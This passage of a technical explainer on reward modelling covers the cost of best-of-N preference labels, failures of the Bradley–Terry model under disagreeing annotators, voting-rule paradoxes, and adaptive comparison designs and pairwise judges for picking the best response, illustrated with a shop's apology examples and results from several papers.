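The second test used prompts from UltraFeedback and responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge. The researchers trained a linear reward model on fixed Llama features. A larger N again helped when pairs were scarce. With N = 16, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Best-vs-worst beat best-vs-random on small datasets and did about equally well on large ones. But there was no crossover, since N = 2 only matched larger values of N when data was plentiful. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity matters less here because the test pairs don't cover all responses evenly. The trade-off therefore has support in one artificial setting,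 but only the benefit of a larger N has appeared on real text so far.

They also varied which responses the language model supplies, making those in a chosen band of scores more or less common. Since the gap between two responses grows with the share of responses between them, a developer could generate more candidates that lie between the ones that matter in use. With 512 pairs and N = 4, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy most on safety prompts, and adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. This fits the idea that flawed but harmless responses help to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones.

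The evidence from mathematics problems is less clear. There, they advised including many nearly correct solutions, yet accuracy rose when they removed middling responses. They explain that the language model was already so strong that its middling responses scored as high as the correct answers in the test. That may be right, but the advice is hard to apply in advance if exceptions like this are explained only afterwards. All these tests measure pairwise accuracy, so none shows whether the reward model picks the best response more often.

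### What the labels cost

With N = 16, a quarter of the training pairs gives the same accuracy, but this requires generating 32,768 responses instead of 16,384, and someone has to find the best of every 16.

A knock-out tournament takes N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N responses, because each comparison eliminates only one response. Pukdee and colleagues state that it takes at most log₂N comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds. For 16 responses, the four rounds have 8, 4, 2 and 1 comparisons, or 15 in total.

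The error changes the conclusion. With four comparisons per prompt, the 2,048 pairs would require 8,192 comparisons, the same number as the 8,192 ordinary pairs. With 15 per prompt, they require 30,720, or 3.75 times as many. Best-vs-worst pairs require even more, 45,056 in total, because finding both the best and the worst of 16 responses takes 22 comparisons.

Human judges also make mistakes, which the theory leaves out. Suppose people compare the eight apologies in a knockout tournament, with one judgement per match and A and B placed so that they can meet only in the final. A wins 49% of the time, and in the other cases the data records a different apology as the best.

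Best-of-N preference data can still be worth collecting when a judge can pick the best candidate at a glance, as Pukdee and colleagues suggest for images, or when a model can judge cheaply. If people compare texts two at a time, the 8,192 ordinary pairs give the same accuracy with much less work. A developer who has already run a tournament could also train on all 15 results instead of one pair per prompt.

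## What if no single score explains the judgements?

So far, every response has had a true score, and the better response lost a comparison only through error or bias. But people may want different things. Suppose five of the shop's employees rank apologies A, B and C by personal taste. Three rank them in the order A, B, C, and the other two in the order B, C, A. A then beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0.

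Under the Bradley–Terry model, no set of scores produces these results. A beats B exactly as often as it beats C, so B and C would need equal scores, but everyone prefers B to C.

It is also unclear which apology is best. A is the majority winner, because most employees prefer it to B and most prefer it to C. B has the highest average win rate, at 70%, against 60% for A and 20% for C. Ranking responses by average win rate is known as Borda counting. Asking more employees with the same tastes wouldn't settle which apology is best, because the two rules define "best" differently.

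### The closest Bradley–Terry model

As described earlier, training then returns the scores of the closest Bradley–Terry model. With unlimited data, as Pukdee and colleagues proved, these scores minimise

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big)$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons spent on the pair and $p_{ij}$ the share of people who prefer response i to response j. At the minimum, every response has as many predicted wins as actual ones:

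$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,\big(p_{ij}-\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big)=0$$

If the employees compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so B comes first. The model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time (the true figure is 60%), that B beats C 82% of the time (100%), and that C beats A 22% of the time (40%). Each prediction is 17.6 percentage points too low. The errors run in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A, so each response's predicted win rate is too low against one opponent and too high by the same amount against the other. Scores can't represent such a circle, and more data doesn't make it smaller.

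The distortion in Pukdee and colleagues' simulation, described earlier, consisted of up to 20 circles like this one per prompt, which is why the scores converged while the predicted win probabilities stayed wrong. But convergence doesn't guarantee that the scores rank two responses correctly. In the example of the five employees, 58% would prefer B to A without the circle and 60% prefer A to B with it, yet the scores are the same in both cases.

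The weights matter too. The employees' opinions are the same in every row of this table:

| How often A meets B, relative to each other pair | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equally often | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 | B |
| twice as often | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | tie |
| ten times as often | 1.55 | 1.24 | 0 | A |

Such a design can arise without planning. If people compare random pairs of a language model's responses, and the model writes C less than half as often as either A or B, then A ranks first.

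A related problem arises when two good responses, X and Y, have each been compared only with the same weak response, Z. The Bradley–Terry model infers the missing comparison by multiplying odds. If X beats Z 99% of the time and Y beats Z 98% of the time, the implied chance that X beats Y is 67%. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) points out that this figure is very sensitive to small changes in the other two. If training puts X's chance against Z at 98.01% instead, X and Y are almost tied, and at 99.99% the implied chance is 99.5%. (The paper gives 96%, but its own formula gives 99.5%.) Below 98%, Y would rank ahead of X, so a small error in fitting lopsided pairs can change which response is picked as best.

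### People the reward model can't tell apart

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a group's preferences may not follow a Bradley–Terry model even if each individual's do. Suppose half the judges score X 2 points above Y and Y 2 points above Z, while the other half score all three equally. The group then prefers X to Y 69% of the time, and Y to Z 69% of the time. A single set of scores that fits both rates would imply that the group prefers X to Z 83% of the time, but the true rate is 74%.

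*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that influences a judgement but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who is judging or which instructions they had. The paper proves that if every response has its own free score and people compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores rank responses exactly by Borda count.

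Their main example does change the top choice. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and slightly prefer other content, but a few have low incomes and would benefit greatly. The reward model therefore scores leaving the information out higher, even though including it has a higher average benefit.

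With only two options, any rule that follows the majority goes wrong in the same way as Borda counting, because the votes don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone. Noisy choices reveal a little about strength of preference, but not enough. If half the people score X 2 points below Y and the other half score it 5 points above, X gets 55.6% of the votes. If the other half instead score it 50 points above, X gets 56.0%, although its average lead has risen from 1.5 points to 24. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that for this reason no algorithm can reliably estimate the average score, even with just two people and unlimited data.

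This loss of information is also defensible. Borda counting averages each response's position across people's rankings, so nobody gains influence by feeling strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Borda counting also rewards dishonest answers. If the three employees who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's win rate drops to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

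The effect also appears in real data. In one half of the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators picked the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, each with one safe and one harmful response. A model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful response higher 4% of the time, one trained only on the helpfulness half 52%, and one trained on both 25%. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful response, so it isn't a usable alternative to the model trained on both.

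They then trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, which is wide where the two kinds of annotator disagree. Ranking responses by the mean of that distribution, their best version chose the harmful response 32% of the time. Ranking by a very low percentile, which penalises disagreement, reduced this to 13% without any loss of accuracy on helpfulness. How the models treat disagreement clearly changes which response wins here. Caution is easy to justify when one response is harmful, but it would also mark down an unusual apology that most customers love and a few dislike.

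### Adding a response, or copying one

Without C, A would have come first, because the employees prefer A to B by 3 to 2. Adding C puts B first, although nobody considers C the best and nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that the order of two responses should depend only on how people compare those two. Switching to another voting rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, the only rules for combining rankings into one that satisfy this condition and respect unanimous preferences are those that always follow the same person.

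A language model often writes almost the same response several times, and these near-duplicates can change which response ranks first. Suppose the data also includes three near-copies of A, each of which ties with A and does as well as A against B and C. If people compare all pairs equally often, A's win rate is now 54% and B's is 52%, because B is compared with four versions of A, its toughest opponent. A replaces B at the top, even though the copies add no new information about what people want.

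Procaccia and colleagues proved that the usual penalised maximum likelihood method isn't robust to such copies. Their remedy weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data, so near-copies divide one share between them. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. They proved that adding a near-copy hardly changes the resulting scores. If the four versions of A together count as much as B alone or C alone, B comes first again, as it did before the copying. The method keeps the result stable, but it doesn't replace the Borda winner with the majority winner.

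Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment with descriptions of Paris. One language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave descriptions focused on romance the highest average score, but after the researchers added near-copies, it gave the highest to those focused on art. With the weighted method, the averages barely changed. So near-copies can change which topic scores highest under the standard method, at least with simulated annotators and a dataset built to show the effect. The researchers say this doesn't show how common harmful duplicates are in practice.

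### Unanimous preferences and shared features

If scores are free and the numbers of comparisons are equal, a response that everyone ranks above another always gets the higher score. Anyone who prefers the worse response to a third response must also prefer the better one to that third response, so the better one has the higher win rate.

This guarantee fails when the reward model computes scores as a weighted sum of features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a linear reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with nearly any other convex loss, can rank a response above one that every person prefers. The result holds even if everyone ranks all the responses, every person's ranking follows from a linear score of their own, and all pairs count equally. (According to a later paper, the proof contains a wrong value that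 can be corrected.)

The counterexample has six responses with two features each, arranged as three pairs of near-copies. People disagree about the order of the three pairs, and fitting those disagreements determines the feature weights. The same weights also set the order within each pair, and for one pair that order is the opposite of what everyone prefers. This violates a basic axiom, but the pair is at the bottom of the majority's ranking, so the theorem doesn't show that the top choice changes.

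Ge and colleagues also prove that the linear model can fail to return the majority's ranking when one exists. With free scores, this kind of failure can change which option comes first. For the five employees, the majority ranking is A, B, C, but training returns B, A, C.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, which counts how many other responses each response beats by majority. The response with the highest count goes first, provided that some linear score can put it there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule fills the remaining places in the same way. A response that most people rank first always comes first, so the employees would get A. But the rule depends on which response the majority prefers in each pair, and one vote per pair is not enough to determine that. They suggest estimating the majority preferences from samples or predicting each person's full ranking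 from a few answers.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) measures how often such violations occur with real people. Each person in a group of five ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic for deliberation. In samples of 500 groups, a linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. The paper's own method, which directly penalises such reversals, reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%.

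However, the study judged both methods on the same rankings it used to fit them, and 768 feature weights can easily fit chance patterns in 3,000 pairs. A reversed majority also often matters little in a group of five, where one person changing sides can turn 3 to 2 into 2 to 3. The study doesn't report how often the top statement changed, but it does show that the linear model rarely contradicts a unanimous group, even though it could in theory.

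### How much worse can the pick be?

An axiom can fail without much harm, so Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the harm directly in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that every person assigns each response a utility between 0 and 1. People choose between two responses according to a Bradley–Terry model in which a utility difference of 1 equals a score gap of β. Distortion is the highest average utility of any response divided by the average utility of the response picked, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that the pick may have only half the average utility of the best response.

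For Borda counting, and so for a Bradley–Terry reward model with free scores and randomly drawn pairs, they proved that distortion is at most

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee less than the expression in brackets without the square when there are many responses. This gives:

| β | Strongest possible preference | Best guarantee of any method | Upper limit for Borda counting |
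|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |

This result is about the top choice itself. Borda counting loses little if individuals are fairly undecided even between their favourite and least favourite response, but it may lose a lot if they have firm and conflicting views. In that case, every other method may lose a lot too.

The guarantee also assumes that the best response is available. Suppose β is 5 and there are three responses, P, Q and R. For 97% of people, R has a utility of 1, P has 0.2 and Q has 0. For the other 3%, Q has 1 and the others have 0. P's average utility is more than six times Q's, and people choose P over Q 71% of the time. Against R, however, P wins 3.2% of the time and Q wins 3.6%, because a few people strongly prefer Q. If P and Q are compared with each other less than about a hundredth as often as each is compared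 with R, the reward model scores Q above P. This does no harm as long as R is among the candidates, but if a best-of-N pool contains P and Q without R, the reward model picks Q.

Gölz and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that distortion can grow exponentially with β when a language model must stay close to its original behaviour and so can't produce R often enough. The construction is extreme, since P and Q are hardly ever compared with each other. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large distortion can get when the compared responses come from the same distribution as the candidates, which is the more natural case for best-of-N.

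### Models that allow cycles

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If one employee ranks the apologies A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. There is no majority winner, and the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score.

A general preference model can represent such cycles because it takes two responses as input and predicts how often people prefer the first. Nash learning from human feedback uses such a model to look for a way of choosing responses, possibly at random, that wins at least half the time on average against any alternative. If there is a majority winner, the method always returns it. For the five employees, it returns A however often each pair is compared, as long as each pair has enough votes to show its win rate. For the three employees whose preferences form a cycle, it returns each apology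 a third of the time.

This approach changes the top choice, and Gölz and colleagues proved that it achieves the best guarantee in their table. It keeps that guarantee even when the language model must stay close to its original behaviour and some pairs are compared far more often than others. However, the proof assumes that every pair of responses eventually gets many comparisons. With sparse data, a general preference model must predict most pairs from shared features, as a reward model does, but it has more to learn because no common score links its predictions. It is also slower to use, because comparing all pairs among 64 candidates takes 2,016 predictions, whereas a reward model needs 64.

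### How much do people disagree?

The agreement rates of roughly 75% reported earlier are compatible with either a single score plus noise or real differences in taste. The violation rates in Nasipuri and colleagues' data imply that all five people in a group agreed on about a quarter of the pairs, compared with one in 16 if they had flipped coins. People therefore agreed much more than by chance, but at least one person dissented on about three-quarters of the pairs. Topics for deliberation probably divide people more than apologies for a late parcel do.

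Cycles are harder to measure because detecting one takes at least three compared pairs on the same prompt, and most preference datasets have only one. Even with enough pairs, single votes produce many cycles by chance. With the true scores used in earlier sections, one vote on each pair among A, B and C gives a cycle 20% of the time, even though the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Only repeated votes on each pair can show whether the underlying preferences are cyclic. Inconsistent verdicts from language-model judges may likewise reflect either noise or a real cycle.

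Majority cycles among a few responses are probably uncommon in practice. If five people ranked three responses at random, the majority preferences would form a cycle only 6.9% of the time. If many people ranked eight responses at random, no response would beat every other by majority in about 42% of cases, but shared tastes usually make this much rarer. The five employees' rankings contain no majority cycle, yet the two rules still give different results. So ordinary disagreement between people is probably a more frequent problem for selection than cyclic preferences.

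### Where one score is enough

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores can rank responses by their average utility even when people disagree. They model each person's utility for a response as its average utility plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, the ranking is correct except under some unusual distributions. The deviations don't need to have the logistic form that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But they don't follow the same distribution when some responses divide people more than others, as the Pell Grant information does.

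A second defence requires no assumption about people. If the compared pairs are independent random draws from the language model's responses, the fitted free scores rank each response by how often people prefer it to another random draw. Shah and Wainwright's guarantee for counting wins uses the same definition of quality. Borda counting therefore picks the right response for a developer who wants a high win rate over the language model's usual output, and B is the best of the three apologies for that purpose. With sparse data and shared features, the reward model only approximates this ranking.

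The practical success of reward models is weaker evidence, because much of it comes from mathematics, coding and factual questions, where people would mostly agree on the right answer after checking it. On benchmarks of personal preferences, scores predicted best-of-N results poorly. For an apology, which is partly a matter of taste, the choice between A and B may depend on the voting rule and the comparison design. Returning both A and B avoids much of this problem. Both voting rules and every row of the comparison-frequency table put them ahead of C, so the employee who sends the apology can choose between A and B.

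## How much does it help to choose each comparison in the light of earlier ones?

A knockout tournament is the simplest design in which earlier results decide later comparisons. With eight candidates, the winner has to win three matches. Suppose the best response wins each match with probability 0.75. With one judgement per match, it wins the tournament 0.75³ = 42% of the time. If several independent judges vote on each match, the chances improve:

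| Judgements per match | Best response wins a match | Best response wins the tournament | Total judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 42% | 7 |
| 3 | 84% | 60% | 21 |
| 5 | 90% | 72% | 35 |
| 9 | 95% | 86% | 63 |

Once one side has five of the nine votes in a match, the remaining votes can't change the result, so stopping there gives the same winner. If every match is as lopsided as the best response's matches, this takes about 46 judgements instead of 63.

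A fixed number of votes per match is also too many for easy matches and too few for close ones. Apology A beats H in 97% of single judgements, so nine votes are more than enough for that pair, but nine votes put A ahead of B only 62% of the time.

### Setting aside the clear cases

Comparing all 28 pairs of apologies equally often took about 3,200 judgements to find the best one with 95% certainty. The shop could instead start with ten judgements on each pair, or 280 in total. By the same normal approximation, A and B would then have the most wins about 98% of the time. The shop would drop the other six and collect 380 more judgements comparing A with B, which would put the better one first 97.5% of the time. It would again be about 95% certain of finding the best apology, but with 660 judgements instead of 3,200.

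That plan uses the true scores to decide when to drop candidates and how many. An actual algorithm has to work this out from the results. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, proposed one called SEEKS, which works in rounds:

1. Find k responses that are approximately the best, and take roughly the worst of them as the pivot. The pivot is then close to the boundary between the k-th and (k+1)-th.
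2. Compare every other undecided response with the pivot until its win rate is clearly above or below one half, or until it reaches a maximum number of comparisons.
3. Accept the clearly better responses into the top k and discard the clearly worse ones.
4. Halve the tolerance and repeat with the undecided responses, until k are accepted or only k are left.

Halving the tolerance quadruples the maximum number of comparisons per response, but only the undecided responses incur that cost.

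SEEKS doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a true order exists, that a better response wins more than half its comparisons, and that win probabilities change consistently along the order. Write Δᵢ for how far response i's win probability is from one half when it meets the nearest response across the boundary (the (k+1)-th for a response in the top k, the k-th for any other). Ren and colleagues proved that SEEKS finds the right top k with probability at least 1−δ, using on average at most of the order of

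$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}\left(\log\frac{N}{\delta}+\log\log\frac{1}{\Delta_i}\right)$$

comparisons. They also proved a worst-case lower bound with log(1/δ) in place of log(N/δ), so SEEKS is at most a logarithmic factor from the optimum in the worst case.

Using earlier results to choose each comparison saves comparisons because some responses are easy to discard. For the best of the eight apologies, the terms 1/Δᵢ² add up to 859, and A and B account for 94% of that. If all eight responses were as close to the boundary as A and B, the sum would be 3,222. For the best two apologies, the corresponding sums are 115 and 222, so the saving is smaller. By this measure, there is no saving when the best response has a small lead over seven equally good ones, because no candidate is easy to discard.

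A shop that would accept B in place of A can save more. Ren and colleagues call a selection good enough if each chosen response beats each rejected one with probability at least 1/2 − ε. With ε = 0.05, B qualifies as the best apology, since it beats A 45% of the time. This takes of the order of

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{\delta}$$

comparisons, and no method can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The method that achieves it is a kind of knockout. It splits the responses into groups of up to 2k, keeps k from each group, and repeats with a stricter tolerance as fewer responses remain.

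In simulations where the better response in every pair won 60% of the time, this tournament needed fewer comparisons than a simpler method only when k was 1 or 2. For larger k, the simpler method needed fewer, despite its worse theoretical bound. Ren and colleagues also tested their algorithms on votes for 12 candidates in an Irish election and on preferences among 28 web pages. Neither dataset satisfies the assumptions, but every run returned the correct top one or top four, as defined by average win rate.

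### The game between designer and adversary

SEEKS is optimal only up to a factor, and constant factors mattered a lot for small N. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) closes the gap to optimal when each response has a score and the probability that one response beats another is a known function of the difference in their scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

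They start with the k(N−k) pairs that decide a shortlist, which they call boundary pairs. Each has one response inside the true top k and one outside. An algorithm can stop once the data rules out every set of scores that would reverse the order of any boundary pair.

This leads to a game. A designer decides what share w of the comparisons each pair receives. An adversary then picks a boundary pair and the scores r′ that reverse it while staying as hard as possible to tell from the true scores r. The value of the game is

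$$\Gamma^*=\max_{w}\;\min_{\text{boundary pairs}}\;\min_{r'\text{ reversing the pair}}\;\sum_{a,b}w_{ab}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ab}\,\big\|\,p'_{ab}\big)$$

where p and p′ are the win probabilities under the two sets of scores. It measures how much evidence an average comparison provides against the most stubborn wrong answer. As δ goes to zero, any method that keeps its error below δ for all scores needs at least about log(1/δ)/Γ* comparisons on average.

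For A against B alone, 1/Γ* is about 201. Adding the other six apologies raises it to at most 225, because the designer can compare A with each of the others and use 89% of the comparisons for A against B. When the required certainty is very high, finding the best of eight therefore takes at most 12% more comparisons than deciding between A and B alone.

The designer in this game knows the true scores, but Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm doesn't, so it learns the solution as it goes. After each comparison, it refits the scores and stops if the data would be much less likely whichever boundary pair was reversed. Otherwise, it picks a boundary pair at random and finds the best-fitting scores that reverse it. It then shifts future comparisons towards the pairs that would best rule those scores out, while keeping a small, shrinking share for exploring all pairs. Goldberger and Rudi proved that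 the algorithm's average number of comparisons, divided by log(1/δ), approaches 1/Γ*. No earlier method for this problem had a guarantee that included the constant.

That guarantee concerns very small δ. At a 1% error rate, the formula gives about 920 comparisons for A against B, while a plain majority vote reaches 99% certainty with about 540. The vote's figure is lower because it assumes the gap is known in advance, whereas the algorithm has to keep its error below 1% whatever the gap is.

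Goldberger and Rudi ran simulations at that error rate, with 100 runs per setting:

- With scores drawn at random from a fixed range, their algorithm needed fewer comparisons than SEEKS and another adaptive method at every N and k they tried.
- With evenly spaced scores, it stayed close to a version that knew the ideal shares in advance. But its cost grew with N while that of SEEKS did not, and in some cases even the version with the ideal shares did worse than existing methods.
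- With win probabilities that no set of scores could produce, it remained competitive, though the same weakness appeared as N grew.

The weakness is the stopping rule. Its threshold rises with the spread of the scores and is too strict unless δ, the allowed probability of error, is tiny. Every method returned the correct top k in every run, which suggests that they all collect more comparisons than a 1% risk of error requires. For a team that needs only 95% certainty, concentrating comparisons near the top-k boundary is more useful than the exact guarantee.

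### Choosing training pairs for a reward model

Eliminating a response saves effort because it needs no more comparisons. In reward-model training, each label adjusts weights that all responses share, so comparing two poor responses can still improve the choice between two good ones. Choosing each comparison based on earlier ones therefore avoids less waste.

Some of the possible reduction in comparisons doesn't depend on earlier labels, because a developer can choose the mix of pairs before anyone judges them. In the earlier example, 90% of pairs differ only in the explanation and 10% only in compensation, so 1,000 random pairs include about 100 that differ in compensation. Choosing equal numbers of each kind gives 100 such pairs in a set of only 200.

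Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, do use the earlier labels. They start from a pool of unlabelled pairs and want the reward model to order every one of them correctly. For each pair, the current model gives an estimated score gap and a margin of error. Their greedy rule asks people about the pair for which

$$\text{margin of error}-|\text{estimated gap}|$$

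is largest. A negative value means the order is already settled. Suppose the pool contains three pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Margin minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Zhao and Jun's rule picks the second pair. Choosing only by the widest margin would pick the first, although its order is clear, and choosing only by the smallest gap would pick the third, where there is little left to learn.

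One example has d weights and one pair for each weight, where one pair has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reducing every margin equally needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while the greedy rule needs d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 labels versus 200. But no two pairs share a weight, so the example resembles the classical setting more than a typical reward model.

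The experiment on real data used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons to train a linear reward model on fixed features from Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. Labels came in batches of 50. The experiment compared the greedy rule with random sampling and four other selection rules over 50 runs. The greedy rule had the highest pairwise accuracy on new pairs. One of the other rules, which spreads comparisons over the features without using the labels, did well early but then stopped improving. The rule that picks the pair with the smallest gap started slowly and caught up.

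They also tested selection directly, which is rare in this literature. Another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Each trained reward model picked one response per prompt, and two much stronger reward models scored the picks. They then measured the percentage by which the greedy rule's gain over a random pick exceeded each rival's. If a rival's picks score 1.0 above a random response and the greedy rule's score 1.1 above it, the improvement is 10%. The greedy rule did better than all five rivals at all three labelling budgets on both models' scores, though some of the confidence intervals included zero.

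This is encouraging evidence that active choice can improve best-of-eight selection, but it comes from a linear model on fixed features, and no people judged the picks. Ordering every pair is also not quite the right goal for selection, because the rule uses labels on a near-tie between G and H as readily as on one between A and B.

### Evidence that random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing pairs actively rather than at random. It tested this on language models trained with online DPO, in which the model writes new responses during training and a judge labels pairs of them. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest estimated score gaps. The random method drew pairs at random and used the same number of labels.

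These are the shares of harmlessness prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model to its starting version, averaged over three runs:

| Judge | Model trained | Random pairs | Active choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
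| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Active choice beat random choice once, by less than a percentage point. It took 181 seconds of computing per cycle, against 9 for random pairs, or 20.2 times as long. It didn't reduce the need for expensive human labels here, which could have made the extra computing worthwhile.

The exceptions came with two other judges, one weak and one specialised in safety. With these judges, some runs with random pairs collapsed, and the model lost much of its general ability. For Gemma-2B with the safety judge, accuracy on standard tests fell by 9.6 points on average with random pairs and stayed level with active choice. The average win rate was also higher with active choice (76% against 55%), but that difference is very uncertain because there were only three runs, with a spread of about 20 points.

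The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Zhao and Jun look for pairs whose order is unclear, while the method that Oh and colleagues tested selects pairs that the model already separates widely. One paper trains a reward model and the other trains a language model. Oh and colleagues note that they tried only one active method, on models of at most 7 billion parameters. Their result shows that a plausible selection rule can do worse than chance, but it does not prove that active choice is useless. Random pairs remain a sensible default, and a cleverer rule should have to beat them.

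### Comparing candidates at the time of use

Comparisons can also help after training, when a model compares the candidates directly instead of scoring them one by one. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a judge that always takes two responses. It runs a knockout tournament to find only the best candidate, or compares every pair and computes Elo ratings to rate them all. It can also judge each match several times and take the majority. *Joint Consistency* (2026) lists other ways to turn such results into a ranking, including the Bradley–Terry model.

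It is not clear that a judge gains from seeing both responses at once. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used the same preference data to train pairwise models, which see both responses, and models that score each response separately. On RewardBench, the pairwise model scored higher with two larger base models (81.2% against 79.1%, and 78.2% against 72.7%) but much lower with a smaller one (53.8% against 65.5%).

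Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, measured how much a knockout helps with actual selection. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the smaller GPT-5-mini judged the matches. It judged each pair in both orders, because such judges often favour one position, and the winner was chosen at random if the two verdicts disagreed. In one version, the judge said which solution was better. In another, five judges each assessed one aspect, such as logical soundness, and then voted. The problems came from two mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT), a set of very hard multiple-choice questions (HLE), and a task of naming a legal chess move.

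| Method | Model calls | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model scores | 8 | 68.0% | 30.1% | 11.7% | 58.3% |
| Knockout, one general judgement per match | 14 | 66.7% | 28.0% | 10.3% | 59.3% |
| Knockout, five general judgements per match | 70 | 69.3% | 31.2% | 11.0% | 61.7% |
| Separate yes-or-no approvals on five aspects | 40 | 78.0% | 36.6% | 12.7% | 62.0% |
| Knockout, votes on five aspects | 70 | 82.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% | 70.0% |

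The general knockout is hardly better than the reward model, even with five judgements per match. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the solutions and a smaller Gemini model judging, it was no better on any of the four tasks. Going from one judgement to five adds at most 3.2 points in the table. In the example at the start of this section, by contrast, five independent judgements would have raised the best response's chances from 42% to 72%. The settings differ, since several of the eight solutions may be correct, but the small gain fits Guan and Du's explanation that a judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

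Asking about different aspects of a response helps much more than choosing each comparison in the light of earlier ones. On AIME, asking about aspects adds 13 points to the knockout with five general judgements, while replacing separate approvals with a knockout adds 5. Across three language models and five tasks, the knockout with aspects did best in 14 of 15 cases. The comparison with the reward model is a little unfair, though, because the judges were different and probably more capable models. Nearly all the tasks also had checkable answers, so the results may not carry over to apologies.

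In 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and an incorrect solution, the majority of the aspect judges preferred the correct one. If only one of eight solutions were correct and the matches were independent, a knockout would return it between 48% and 79% of the time. Changing the bracket made little difference in the experiments because most problems had several correct solutions.

The knockout also processes more text than separate approvals. Each call includes two solutions, so the knockout processes about 3.5 times as much text with eight long solutions, and up to about four times as much in larger pools. It is also slower because its rounds must run one after another.

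For a large pool, a developer can let the reward model choose a shortlist and compare only those candidates directly. Goldberger and Rudi describe such a two-stage process as a common reason for wanting a top k. With 64 candidates, a full knockout on five aspects takes 630 calls, but a knockout among the four highest-scored takes 30, plus 64 reward-model scores that take little compute. This is worthwhile only if the reward model usually includes the best response among its top four, which is easier than ranking it first.

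## How can one tell whether a particular selection is reliable?

Suppose apology A has the highest estimated score, 0.2 ahead of B. Whether the shop can trust this choice depends on how precisely the data determines the gaps between A's score and the other seven. The precision of A's own score is not the right measure, because adding a constant to all eight scores leaves the choice unchanged.

### The standard error of a gap

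Take only A, B and C, each with its own free score, and suppose people compare each of the three pairs 100 times. One comparison carries information p(1−p), which is 0.248 for A against B, 0.197 for A against C and 0.214 for B against C. The information matrix has each response's total information on the diagonal and minus the information of each pair off it. With C's score fixed at 0, the rows for A and B are

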